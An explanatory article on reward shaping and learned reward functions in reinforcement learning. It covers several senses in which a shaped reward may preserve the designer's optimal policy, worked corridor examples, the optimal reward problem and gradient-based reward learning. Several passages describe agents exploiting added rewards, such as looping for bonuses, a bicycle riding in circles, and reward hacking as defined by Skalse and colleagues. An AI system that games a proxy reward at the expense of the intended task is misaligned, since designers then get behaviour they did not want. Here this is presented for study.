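# Whether rewards optimized for learning speed preserve the designer's intended optimal policy

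## Rewards, learners and the two loops of reward design

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring in the most reward. The designer writes the reward to express a task, for example by giving 1 when the agent wins a game or when a robot arm puts a block in the right place. Such a reward can describe the task perfectly and still be very hard to learn from, because the agent may try for a long time before it earns anything. So designers often train agents on a different reward, typically the original plus extra rewards for partial progress. Choosing these extra rewards by hand is fiddly, and since about 2010 researchers have also used optimizers that try out reward functions and keep the ones from which the agent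 learns fastest.

The extra rewards may change which behaviour earns the most reward overall. The agent then learns quickly, but it learns a behaviour that is no longer the best way to do the original task.

### States, policies and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state s' once the agent takes action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. R is here the *true reward*, the one the designer wrote down to express the task. A *policy* π is a rule for picking an action in each state, possibly at random. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the *true return* is their discounted sum:

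r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward of 1 that arrives two steps late is therefore worth γ². J(π) is the average true return of π from the starting state.

For example, suppose three cells, A, B and C, lie in a row and lead to a goal G, where the episode ends. The agent starts at A and can move forward or back; moving back at A leaves it where it is. Entering G gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and γ = 0.9.

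The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the average true return from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the average true return when the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. V* and Q* are the highest values any policy can reach. In the corridor, V* is 1 at C, 0.9 at B and 0.81 at A, since each extra step to the goal multiplies the return by 0.9. Q* for moving forward equals V* at each state. For moving back, it is 0.81 at C and 0.729 at both B and A.

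A policy is optimal if it attains V* in every state. There can be more than one optimal policy, but they all share the same V* and Q* (Yuan, 2022, *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*). For example, a grid with two equally short routes to the goal has more than one. The *optimal policy set* contains all the optimal policies under a given reward. In the corridor, the only one is to move forward everywhere. The set also depends on the discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, includes a small environment where the best first move at γ = 0.9 is different from the best one at γ = 0.2.

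The *learner* is the learning algorithm together with its settings, initial values and limits, and it outputs a policy. Q-learning, a standard example, keeps a table of estimates of Q. After each move, it shifts the entry for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. It usually uses ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. According to Yuan, Q-learning converges to Q* on the condition that it visits every state and action infinitely often, which no actual training run does.

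### Why sparse rewards make learning slow

A Q-learner in the corridor starts with a table of zeros and breaks ties at random. Until it first enters the goal, G, every update replaces a zero with a zero, so it keeps moving at random. It needs twelve moves on average to reach G from A, while the shortest path takes three. The first success changes only the entry for moving forward from C, and the value has to spread back towards A over later visits.

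Twelve moves is manageable, but the problem gets worse very fast in larger tasks. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) calls rewards *sparse* when they arrive only after a long sequence of specific actions. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a grid world whose episodes last 13 steps, just enough to reach the goal without a detour. If only reaching the goal is rewarded, an ε-greedy learner needs on the order of A^13 samples, where A is the number of actions, or about 67 million with four actions. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) derives the same exponential growth for a chain of states with a reward at the far end.

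Dann and colleagues then put breadcrumbs, small extra rewards, every few steps along the shortest path. The number of episodes needed becomes exponential in the spacing of the breadcrumbs rather than the length of the path, because the learner only has to find the next breadcrumb by chance. When the breadcrumbs instead lead into a corner, the learner follows them, gets stuck at the end and again needs exponentially many episodes to find the goal. The optimal policy is the same throughout, so an extra reward can leave the optimum unchanged and still fail to help a particular learner, or even hinder it.

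Training can take far longer with a sparse reward than with a dense one. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that outputs a single number and earns reward according to how close it lands to a target. If the reward is dense, improving steadily with closeness, training time grows with the logarithm of the starting distance, so starting a hundred times further away adds little training time. If the reward is sparse, near zero except close to the target, training time grows exponentially with the starting distance. In the simplest version of the model, starting six effective target widths away rather than three lengthens training roughly a hundred-thousand-fold. If the reward also penalizes effort, the agent may settle on doing nothing.

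In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) studied goal-reaching tasks that earlier work had found to take an uninformed learner exponential time. They proved that a simple change to the reward, penalizing every action, makes these tasks tractable. Changing the learner's initial values also works, so how hard a reward is to learn from depends on both the reward and the learner.

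### Training on one reward, scoring on another

Let F be the extra reward. The agent trains on the *shaped reward* R + F, but the designer still judges it on R alone. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) splits the theory of reward shaping into two questions: whether a solution of the shaped problem also solves the original one, and whether the shaped problem is easier to solve. According to the paper, the first question has established answers for particular forms of F, the best known being those built from potentials, which are functions that assign a number to each state. There is much less theory on the second question, although making the problem easier to solve is the reason for using F.

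When an optimizer chooses F, training has two loops. In the *inner loop* the learner trains on R + F for a fixed *budget* T, counted in steps or episodes. In the *outer loop* a search procedure measures how well the resulting agent does by the true reward, changes F, and runs the inner loop again. As a formula:

F* = argmax over F of E[ S( J(π_1), J(π_2), …, J(π_T) ) ], where π_t = L(R + F, t)

L is the learner, and π_t is the policy it produces after t units of training. J is the true return, as before, and S is a score that turns the sequence of true returns over training into one number. The expectation E averages over randomness in training. Some methods replace R with F during training, so L receives only F. In either case, F affects the score only through what L learns from it.

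Much of the mathematical work leaves out the budget. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define reward shaping as choosing F to maximize J(π), subject to π being optimal for R + F. This formulation is cleaner, but taken literally it makes shaping unnecessary, because with F = 0 the inner loop already returns a policy that is optimal for R, and no policy has a higher true return. An added reward can only raise the true return of a learner that would otherwise fall short of that optimum, whether because of a small budget, poor exploration or a policy class too simple for the task. This is the premise of the optimal reward problem.

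The source of the true return also varies. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent trains on one set of environments and the outer loop scores it on validation environments, because the aim is a policy that generalizes.

### Three scores of learning speed

That leaves S. Kaelbling and colleagues listed "several incompatible measures" of how well an algorithm learns, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still finds no agreed definition of learning speed. Most practice comes down to one of these:

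- *Return at the end of the budget*, J(π_T). Nothing that happens before T counts.
- *Return summed over training*, J(π_1) + … + J(π_T), which is the area under the learning curve. Maximizing it amounts to minimizing regret, the reward lost by having to learn instead of acting optimally from the start.
- *Time to threshold*, the smallest t at which J(π_t) reaches a level τ that the designer has set. Shorter is better, so S is minus this time.

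The scores can disagree about which F is best. Suppose two candidate reward terms are tested in the corridor with a budget of 100 episodes. With the first, the agent reaches a true return of 0.6 at episode 11 and stays there. With the second, it earns nothing until episode 61 and then gets 0.81, the optimum, from then on. End-of-budget return favours the second, 0.81 to 0.6, while summed return favours the first, 54 to 32.4. Time to threshold favours the first at τ = 0.5 but the second at τ = 0.7, which the first never reaches. The choice of score alone can therefore determine whether the outer loop keeps a reward that leads to the optimal policy.

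The slow candidate is not obviously the better choice. Kaelbling and colleagues note that, in many applications, an agent that quickly reaches a plateau at 99% of the optimum may be preferable to one that is guaranteed to become optimal eventually but learns slowly at first. A plateau at 0.6 out of 0.81 is only about 74% of the optimum, yet selecting by summed return would still favor it if the budget is short enough.

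Each score can mislead. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns that an average over the learning curve hides sharp drops, and that a lucky run can cross a threshold long before the agent has learned anything sensible. Largely for this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting the learning curve itself alongside final performance. Time to threshold also ignores everything after the crossing, so a reward term that gets the agent to τ and then steers it away from the optimum scores as well as one that takes it there.

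None of these scores counts the inner-loop runs needed to find F, and there may be a great many of them. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) raises the equivalent question of whether to count practice time for agents that first practise on easier tasks. Leaving out the search is probably fair if the reward term will train many later agents, but it is hard to justify if the term will be used only once.

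### A bonus in the corridor

A designer might reasonably add a bonus c to the corridor, which the agent receives every time it enters B. Starting from A, an agent moving at random needs twelve moves on average to reach G but only two to reach B, so the bonus gives it something to learn from almost immediately.

The problem is that the agent can enter B more than once. Suppose it is at C. Stepping into G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent could instead step back into B, collect c, and return to C two moves later. The delay reduces the value of the goal to γ² = 0.81, so the detour is worth c + 0.81, compared with 1 for entering G directly. The detour is better if c exceeds 1 − γ² = 0.19. In that case it is better every time the agent reaches C, so the agent never enters G.

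Looping between A and B gives the same threshold. From A, the loop pays c on the first move and on every second move after that:

c + γ²c + γ⁴c + … = c / (1 − γ²)

The direct route yields a reward of c once, when it passes through B, and a reward of 1 two steps later, for a discounted return of c + γ². The loop has a higher return exactly when c > 1 − γ².

With c = 0.3, the shaped return from A is 0.3 / 0.19 = 1.58 for the loop and 0.3 + 0.81 = 1.11 for the direct route. Every optimal policy for the shaped reward moves forward from A and back from C, and either move from B is optimal. None of these policies ever enters G, so a learner that solves the shaped problem perfectly gets a true return of 0, the lowest possible on the task.

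With c = 0.1, the direct route returns 0.91 against 0.53 for the alternative, and forward remains the best move in every cell. At c = 0.19 both return 1, although the direct route has a true return of 0.81 and the alternative 0. Such ties are a problem for the formula without a budget. Zeng and colleagues note that it is well defined only if all optimal policies for R + F have the same true return, or if an extra rule selects among them.

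Real learners fall into such loops. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for progress. As Bahrpeyma recounts, it rode in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. In the corridor, even a small bonus can cause this, because the threshold 1 − γ² shrinks as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, any bonus above about 0.02, a fiftieth of the goal reward, gives the loop a higher return than reaching the goal.

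## What it means to preserve the intended optimal policy

In the corridor, a bonus of 0.1 for entering B leaves walking to the goal as the best policy, while a bonus of 0.3 makes it best never to arrive. So the smaller bonus preserves the optimal policy, in one sense of the word. At least five senses are worth separating, because a reward term can satisfy one and fail another:

- *Universal preservation*: the shaped reward R + F has the same optimal policy set as R under any dynamics, meaning any rule for how actions lead to next states.
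- *Local preservation*: R + F and R have the same optimal policy set in one given environment.
- *Approximate preservation*: every policy that is optimal for R + F has a true return within ε of the highest possible. (This ε is a tolerance, unrelated to the one in ε-greedy exploration.)
- *Preservation in the limit*: the learner's policy approaches optimality for R if training goes on forever.
- *Preservation within the budget*: the policy that the learner has when the budget runs out earns a high true return.

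Universal preservation implies local preservation, which implies approximate preservation for any ε. These three depend only on the rewards and the environment, while preservation in the limit and preservation within the budget also depend on the learner. The outer loop measures preservation within the budget, which none of the other four guarantees.

### One environment or all of them

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for local preservation. There must be a way to assign a number ψ(s) to every state so that, for every action a,

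E[ R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s') + γψ(s') ] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R and for no others. ψ is then the optimal value function of the shaped reward. F may change the values of states by any amount, and may make bad actions better or worse, provided the same actions stay on top. The bonus of 0.1 meets the condition with ψ equal to 0.91 at A, 0.9 at B and 1 at C. Moving forward attains exactly these values, while moving back is worth 0.819 at A and B and 0.91 at C.

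The same bonus can change the optimal policy in a different environment. Suppose the door into G sticks, so that a step forward from C gets through only one time in twenty. Pushing at the door is still optimal for the true reward, but it is now worth only 0.34, while stepping back and forth between C and B collects bonuses worth 0.1 / 0.19 = 0.53. Looping is therefore optimal for the combined reward, even though R and F are unchanged. Potential-based rewards avoid this because, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out, they shift every policy's return by an amount that depends only on the starting state.

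A small change in the dynamics can break local preservation. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and F adds 10 to the reward for reaching the first and subtracts 10 for reaching the second. F adds zero on average, so it doesn't affect which policies are optimal. If the probability of reaching the first state rises to 60%, the same F adds 2 on average every time the agent takes that action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version: a change to the reward that makes no difference on average under the old dynamics can produce any average reward wherever the new dynamics differ. An F tuned in a simulator may therefore change which policies are optimal on a real robot.

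The structure of a task can also help preserve the intended optimal policy. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) describes a memory task in which the agent sees ten symbols one after another and then has to play them back in reverse order. The episode ends at the first mistake. In this task, any non-negative bonus computed from what the agent has observed so far is harmless, including some common rewards for novelty.

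Their proof relies on the agent controlling only how many symbols it gets right. It cannot influence which symbols it sees, and the observation never changes during playback. One more correct symbol gives a longer episode with the same observations up to that point, so the total bonus either grows or stays the same, while the true return strictly grows. No policy can gain bonus by giving up true return, so the set of optimal policies is the same for any bonus weight. If the task gives reward only at the end, the proof also assumes γ > 0.9. A mistake ends the episode, so an early mistake brings the reward forward, and under heavy discounting a smaller reward received sooner could be worth more than a larger one received later.

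This preservation holds locally but not universally. The corridor's bonus of 0.3 belongs to the same class, since it is non-negative and depends only on what the agent observes, but it changes the corridor's optimal policy because the agent there can choose to see B again. In the experiments, two novelty bonuses shifted success on the memory task by no more than 0.08. That result is consistent with the proposition but does not follow from it, because a bonus can leave the optimal policy unchanged and still affect learning.

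### Nearly optimal, or optimal eventually

Most designers do not need the optimal policy sets to be exactly equal. If two routes to a goal are equally short, a small bonus along one of them can make that route the only optimal one. Local preservation then fails because the set has shrunk, but the agent's true return is unchanged, so approximate preservation holds with ε = 0. Now suppose the corridor had a second route from A that took four moves rather than three. A bonus that made the agent prefer it would reduce true return by 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081, and a designer might accept that loss in exchange for much faster learning.

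Skalse and Abate show how to bound such losses. They define a family of distances between reward functions, called STARC metrics, which ignore differences that cannot affect how the rewards rank policies, such as overall scale. Let d be the distance between R and R + F. If the agent replaces one policy with another that is at least as good under R + F, it loses at most

U · d · (J_max − J_min)

of true return, where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest true returns of any policy and U is a constant. So a small d gives approximate preservation. A large d does not rule it out, because the distance also reflects disagreements about policies that are nowhere near optimal.

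Preservation in the limit is weaker in a different way, since it allows the shaped reward to have the wrong optimum for most of training. Suppose the designer halves the 0.3 bonus every thousand episodes. The first halving takes it to 0.15, below the threshold of 0.19, after which walking to the goal is optimal. A Q-learner that keeps exploring will eventually unlearn the loop, but a designer who can run only a thousand episodes would stop training while looping is still optimal under the shaped reward.

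### A preserving reward that fails and a distorting one that works

Universal preservation and preservation within the budget are independent, as a very simple Q-learner in the corridor shows. It starts from a table of zeros, always takes the action with the highest estimate, breaks ties at random, and completely overwrites an entry at each update. Episodes have a time limit.

The first added reward is potential-based, with Φ = 1 at A and 0 elsewhere. The agent gets −1 for leaving A, 0.9 for returning, and −0.1 for each move it spends waiting there. Walking to the goal is still optimal, as it would be under any dynamics. But within its first two moves the learner steps forward from A and records a value of −1 for that action. Its estimate for waiting falls to −0.1, −0.19, −0.271 and so on, approaching −1 without reaching it, so waiting always looks better than leaving. The learner may reach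 the goal by chance during its first episode, but after that its true return is 0 however long it trains, unless it explores at random.

With a bonus of 0.3 instead, the same learner finds a loop almost immediately in seven runs out of eight and also ends up with a true return of 0. In the remaining run, the ties at B and C are broken in favor of moving forward, and after three episodes its estimates for moving forward are 1.11 at A, 0.9 at B and 1 at C. It has never tried moving back from B or C, so it goes straight to the goal and earns the optimal true return of 0.81. Averaged over runs, the true return is about 0.10 with the bonus, which changes the optimal policy, and 0 with the reward that preserves it.

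The lucky run also depends on when training stops. Suppose the learner now takes a random action 10% of the time. A single step back from B or C is enough for it to learn that looping gives more reward, and such a step happens in about one episode in ten. The probability that the learner still has the optimal policy falls to 60% after five more episodes and below 1% after fifty.

Neural networks can get stuck much as the learner at A does. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained six kinds of network on a task in which an agent has to find an invisible path to a goal, and any step off the path sends it back to the start. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, average success ranged from 6% to 20%. When each step off the path also carried a penalty of 1/128, all six ended at 0%. The agents stayed on squares they had learned were safe and never reached the goal in 20 million steps.

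The paper treats the optimum as unchanged because an agent can avoid every fall. That is true only of an agent that already knows the path, but staying put is a poor policy whether or not the agent knows it. With a novelty bonus added, the best networks reached the goal in almost 60% of episodes, and one of them fell about seven times per episode, which reduced its reward by only about 0.05. Neither of the novelty bonuses tested is guaranteed in general to preserve the optimum.

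### Rankings and unhackability

Two related notions concern all policies, not just the best ones. The stricter one requires R + F to rank all policies in the same order as R. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when R + F can be built from R by adding a potential-based term, multiplying by a positive constant, and shifting reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward. Local preservation allows far more choices of F than this requirement does.

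The bonus of 0.1 preserves the optimal policy but not the ranking of all policies. Suppose a dawdler leaves A with probability 0.1 per move and then walks straight to the goal, while a looper steps between A and B forever. The dawdler has a true return of 0.43 and the looper 0, but with the bonus the dawdler gets 0.48 and the looper 0.53. A learner that switches from dawdling to looping therefore raises its shaped return and loses all its true return. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent because practical algorithms often miss the optimum.

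F can preserve the optimal policy without preserving the ranking of policies only because it can be tailored to one true reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that if F has to preserve the optimal policy set for every possible R, it must preserve the ranking too. If R is zero everywhere, all policies are optimal. They must then all be optimal under F alone, so F gives every policy the same return and cannot change any ranking. This guarantee does not apply to an outer loop that tunes F to a single R.

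The other notion is *unhackability*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. With the bonus of 0.1, the original and modified rewards are hackable because they rank the dawdler and the looper in opposite orders. No such pair exists among the corridor's eight deterministic policies (those that never choose at random), because only one of them reaches the goal and it ranks first under both rewards.

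More generally, for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, some unhackable pairs of rewards rank the policies differently. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, such pairs exist only when one of the rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a linear function of how often it visits each state and takes each action. If two nonconstant linear functions never rank two points in opposite orders within a region, however small, they must rank all points in it identically. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not change this, since they also fill such a region.

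An unhackable reward can also make an unintended policy optimal. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has three equally valuable rooms to clean. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. But a robot that cleans those two rooms and skips the kitchen is optimal under this reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that unhackability is too restrictive and proposes a threshold on true return instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) defines such a threshold, calling a reward that correlates with the true one hackable if its optimal policy earns less true return than some reference policy. This criterion is close to approximate preservation, with the reference policy setting the standard. It seems more useful than unhackability for testing learned reward terms, which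 almost never preserve the full ranking of policies.

### The written reward and the designer's intention

All of these notions compare a reward with R, which is only what the designer wrote down. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish the task a designer has in mind from the reward meant to express it, and prove that some tasks have no exact expression as a reward. Suppose an agent may take a shortcut in either of two places but not in both, so that three policies are acceptable: taking neither shortcut, only the first, or only the second. In one small environment they describe, any reward that makes these three policies equally good makes the unacceptable one just as good. A reward can still rank the acceptable policies above the unacceptable one if their returns are allowed to differ slightly. For some other tasks, such as certain orderings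 of policies, no reward based on the current state, action and next state can express the task.

A reward can also leave out things the designer cares about. Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid with a goal and a fire, where "reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. In the corridor, R gives 0 to every policy that never reaches G, whatever else it does. If the budget runs out before the learner succeeds, F may largely determine how it fails, and a theorem about optimal policies does not constrain this.

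A preservation theorem compares the optimal policies of R and F, so it reflects the designer's intention only to the extent that R does. If R has a loophole, as many written rewards do, a policy-preserving F keeps the loophole and may help the agent find it sooner.

### What each family of methods aims at

Bahrpeyma classifies shaping methods along three dimensions, one of which is the type of guarantee. This dimension separates the main families well, but they overlap because anchoring, a way of choosing F, can be combined with any form of F.

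| Family | How it works | Sense of preservation it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | An optimizer may choose any F | Within the budget, with no guarantee about the optimum |
| Potential-based | F has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | Universal |
| Vanishing | F shrinks to zero during training | In the limit |
| Corrected | An extra term cancels the effect of an arbitrary bonus on the optimum | Local, or universal if the correction works under any dynamics |
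| Anchored | The outer loop keeps the F whose trained agent earns the most true return | Within the budget, for the learner and environment used in the search |

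## Unrestricted learned rewards and why they change the optimum

An optimizer that can choose any reward will often choose one whose optimal policy differs from the designer's. The University of Michigan group that first studied this systematically regards the change as useful. They argue that the optimal policy for the true reward matters little to an agent that will never reach it.

### The optimal reward problem

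Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, start from animals. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet animals find eating, playing and exploring rewarding in themselves, presumably because animals with such rewards left more offspring. For an artificial agent, the designer takes the place of evolution. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, develops this version at length. The argument goes roughly as follows:

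1. The true reward usually does two jobs: it scores the agent, and it guides the agent's learning or planning.
2. Real agents are limited. They have too little training time, plan only a few steps ahead, or rely on a wrong model of their environment.
3. A limited agent guided by the true reward may earn very little of it.
4. The designer cares about the score, and is free to use another reward for guidance.
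5. So the designer should give the agent whichever reward leads it to earn the most true return.

This is the same outer loop, with the budget as one of several limits on the agent. The score is the true return over the agent's lifetime, including the time spent learning.

If the true reward is among the candidates, the best candidate for any given agent is at least as good for that agent as the true reward. This follows from the definition of a maximum, so it guarantees little. The chosen reward may be worse than the true reward for a different agent, and a search with a few noisy training runs per candidate can miss the best one.

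The step from 3 to 5 is the weak point. Sorg acknowledges that an agent that is bad at maximizing the true reward will probably be bad at maximizing other rewards too, so it is not obvious that changing the reward should help. The evidence that it helps is experimental.

One of Sorg's experiments shows how far the best reward can depart from the designer's. A Q-learning agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer's reward is 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish, but to catch a fish the agent must first carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward at budgets from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, considering only rewards that assign one value to each of three hunger levels.

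The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. With a budget between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it can learn but has too little time left to benefit. The best rewards found for these budgets strongly reward eating worms and strongly penalize eating fish, which reverses the designer's preference. From 26,000 steps, the best rewards favor fish and penalize worms, and the penalty keeps the agent from eating its bait. With the true reward, even after adding the best constant for each budget, the agent switches to fish only when the budget reaches about 40,000 steps.

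So the learned reward helps at both short and long budgets. But an agent that kept the 25,000-step reward for a million steps would continue to avoid fish, and would do so more reliably as it learned better.

A reward that preserves the optimal policy could not have this effect. Singh and colleagues give a second example, in which an agent can open boxes from the start but finds food in them only in the second half of its 20,000-step life. The best reward they found favours opening boxes throughout, so the agent already knows how to open them when the food appears. A bonus that faded as the agent learned might no longer have any influence by then.

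### Six kinds of agent

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separate the effect of the reward from that of the agent's other settings, such as planning depth or learning rate. They define six agents, all scored by true return:

| | Designer's usual settings | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True reward** | A | B | C |
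| **Best available reward** | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in the table gives the designer more options, so it can never lower the true return. The paper's main conjecture is that E beats B in many environments, meaning that a limited agent does better with a different reward even with the best feasible settings.

A second conjecture is that removing the limits removes the benefit, because C is then as good as F. (The paper prints "E and F", but its reasoning concerns C and F, and Sorg's thesis compares those two.) Without limits, the true reward alone yields the best behaviour, which is also why shaping is unnecessary without a budget. The thesis accordingly states the result as a fact.

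Finding the best settings for B and E is intractable, so the experiments compare A with D. Better settings might therefore have produced some of the measured gain without changing the true reward. An experiment in Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line, partly addresses this concern. It uses a Q-learner that stores its estimates at an adjustable resolution. Adding a reward for height helped at every resolution except the coarsest, and from many starting points it helped more than changing the resolution did.

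### Two foraging experiments

The clearest test of the second conjecture varies only the limit on planning depth. A simulated bird lives in a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are corridors joined only at the left. A worm sits at the right end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two. The true reward is 1 per worm eaten.

The bird sees the whole grid, learns a model of how its actions work, and plans d steps ahead. From the worst position it takes a depth of 8 to foresee any reward, and a shallower planner there has nothing to aim for and moves at random. Sorg and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

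β_E · (1 if the bird has just eaten) + β_c · (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this state. The second term is a *recency bonus*, which favours actions the bird has not tried lately. For each depth from 0 to 9 they tuned the two weights on runs of 10,000 steps, then compared the tuned reward with the true one over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials.

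The tuned reward helps most at intermediate planning depths, where in some cases it was worth at least two extra steps of planning. It makes no difference at depth 0, because the bird does not plan, or at depth 8 and above, because the true reward already produces optimal behaviour. The benefit therefore does not simply grow as agents get worse, since they need some competence to use a better reward.

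In a second experiment, the bird plans without a depth limit but can see the worm only when standing on it. The bird's model treats what the bird currently sees as the full state of the world, so the model cannot represent which corridors the bird has already checked.

| Agent | Weights (β_E, β_c) | Worms per step |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by the true reward | 1, 0 | 0.0000086 |
| Moving at random | 0, 0 | 0.0060 |
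| Guided by the tuned reward | 0.147, 0.989 | 0.0745 |
| Unbounded, tracks where the worm could be | – | 0.1153 |

With the true reward, the bird eats fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, while moving at random would get it about 700 times as many. Singh and colleagues explain that the bird's model predicts food wherever it has found food before, so the bird gets stuck pursuing these predictions while the real worm is in another corridor. The recency bonus makes the bird search the corridors systematically. It then finds a worm about every 13 steps, roughly 65% of the unbounded agent's rate.

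The same bonus would mislead a bird without these limits. Suppose it always knows where the worm is and can plan indefinitely far ahead, including how its own bonus will change. Going straight from worm to worm takes 6⅓ steps per worm on average and uses only 19 combinations of location and action. The bird repeats itself often enough that its tuned reward averages at most

0.989 × (1 − 1/19) + 0.147 / 6.33 = 0.960 per step.

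The grid's nine locations and five actions make 45 location-action pairs. A policy that cycles through every pair except eating the worm, including moves into walls, earns 0.989 × (1 − 1/44) = 0.967 per step under the tuned reward. The best policy for the true reward therefore scores lower on the tuned reward than a policy that never eats.

### Learning the reward by gradient

These studies found their rewards by something close to brute force. For the boxes, Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 candidates. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, also from 2010, instead adjust the reward continuously while a single agent lives and acts. The method, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), relies on the fact that a planner turns a reward into behaviour by a fixed calculation, most of which is differentiable. The reward's parameters θ can then be treated as if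 they were the parameters of a policy. At each step:

1. The agent plans d steps ahead using the current reward and gives each action a score Q.
2. It chooses an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely.
3. It calculates how a small change in θ would have changed the probability of that action. This involves the same recursion as planning, with the gradient of the reward in place of the reward.
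4. It adds the result to a decaying record of recent steps.
5. It receives the true reward and moves θ in the direction of that record, in proportion to the reward.

When true reward follows recent actions, PGRD increases the parameters θ that made those actions more likely. For a fixed model, and under some technical conditions, θ converges to a stable point, typically a local optimum of the true return. When d = 0, there is no planning, and PGRD becomes an ordinary policy-gradient method.

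In the foraging grid, now with unreliable movement, adapting the reward raised the true return at every planning depth below 6. At depth 6 the bird could always foresee the food, so adapting the reward didn't help. When the bird was given a false model with no walls between the corridors, it learned more than ten times more slowly, but it eventually reached the optimal true return at all the depths shown.

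It could do so because the reward had a separate entry for every observation and action. Sorg and colleagues prove that such a reward can produce any policy, however wrong the model. Choose any scores C(o, a) that favour the desired actions, and let the agent's reward R_A be

R_A(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ · E[ max over a' of C(o', a') ],

where the expectation uses the agent's own model of the next observation o'. Planning with this reward returns exactly the scores C. But the second term depends on the model. If someone later corrects the model and leaves the reward alone, planning no longer returns C, and the preferred actions may change. In this case, fixing a flaw in the agent can make its behaviour worse.

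PGRD needs a planner to differentiate through. Most neural-network agents have none, and the reward affects their behaviour only through learning. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), Zheng, Oh and Singh therefore differentiate through the learning step itself. With θ now standing for the policy's parameters and η for the reward's, the agent first makes an ordinary update on the shaped reward:

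θ' = θ + α ∇_θ J_{R+F}(θ)

The new policy θ' depends on η, because F does. The method then asks how a change in η would have altered the true return of θ', and adjusts η by the chain rule:

η' = η + β (∂θ'/∂η)ᵀ ∇_θ' J_R(θ')

The two steps alternate throughout training. Adding the learned reward to standard learners of the time improved performance on most of the Atari games and robots simulated in MuJoCo that were tested. Later work trained rewards over whole lifetimes instead of single updates.

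The second equation does not involve the optimal policy for R + F, as a calculation in the corridor illustrates. Let η be the bonus c for entering B, and let each cell have its own parameter that sets the probability of moving forward. Suppose the agent leaves A with probability 0.1 per move, but moves forward from B and C with probability 0.99. After the next update, a larger bonus makes the agent more likely to leave A, which raises the true return, but also more likely to step back from B and C, which lowers it. Because the agent almost never steps back, one update hardly changes the probabilities of doing so. The first effect is therefore over 5,000 times larger than the second, and the method raises c.

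For small updates, this gradient does not depend on c, so it does not change at 0.19, where looping becomes optimal. If the agent began to step back from C, the second effect would grow and could eventually push the bonus down again. A new learner trained on a frozen copy of the reward would not get this correction. The result also depends on the starting policy. For an agent that moves at random in every cell, the gradient is negative, so the method lowers the bonus. Looking only one update ahead also introduces bias of its own.

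### Rewards written by language models

Language models now write reward functions as code, which can reward anything the programming interface exposes. Some systems, such as Eureka, also run an evolutionary search over many candidate functions. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that their generated rewards are not restricted to the potential-based form and are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

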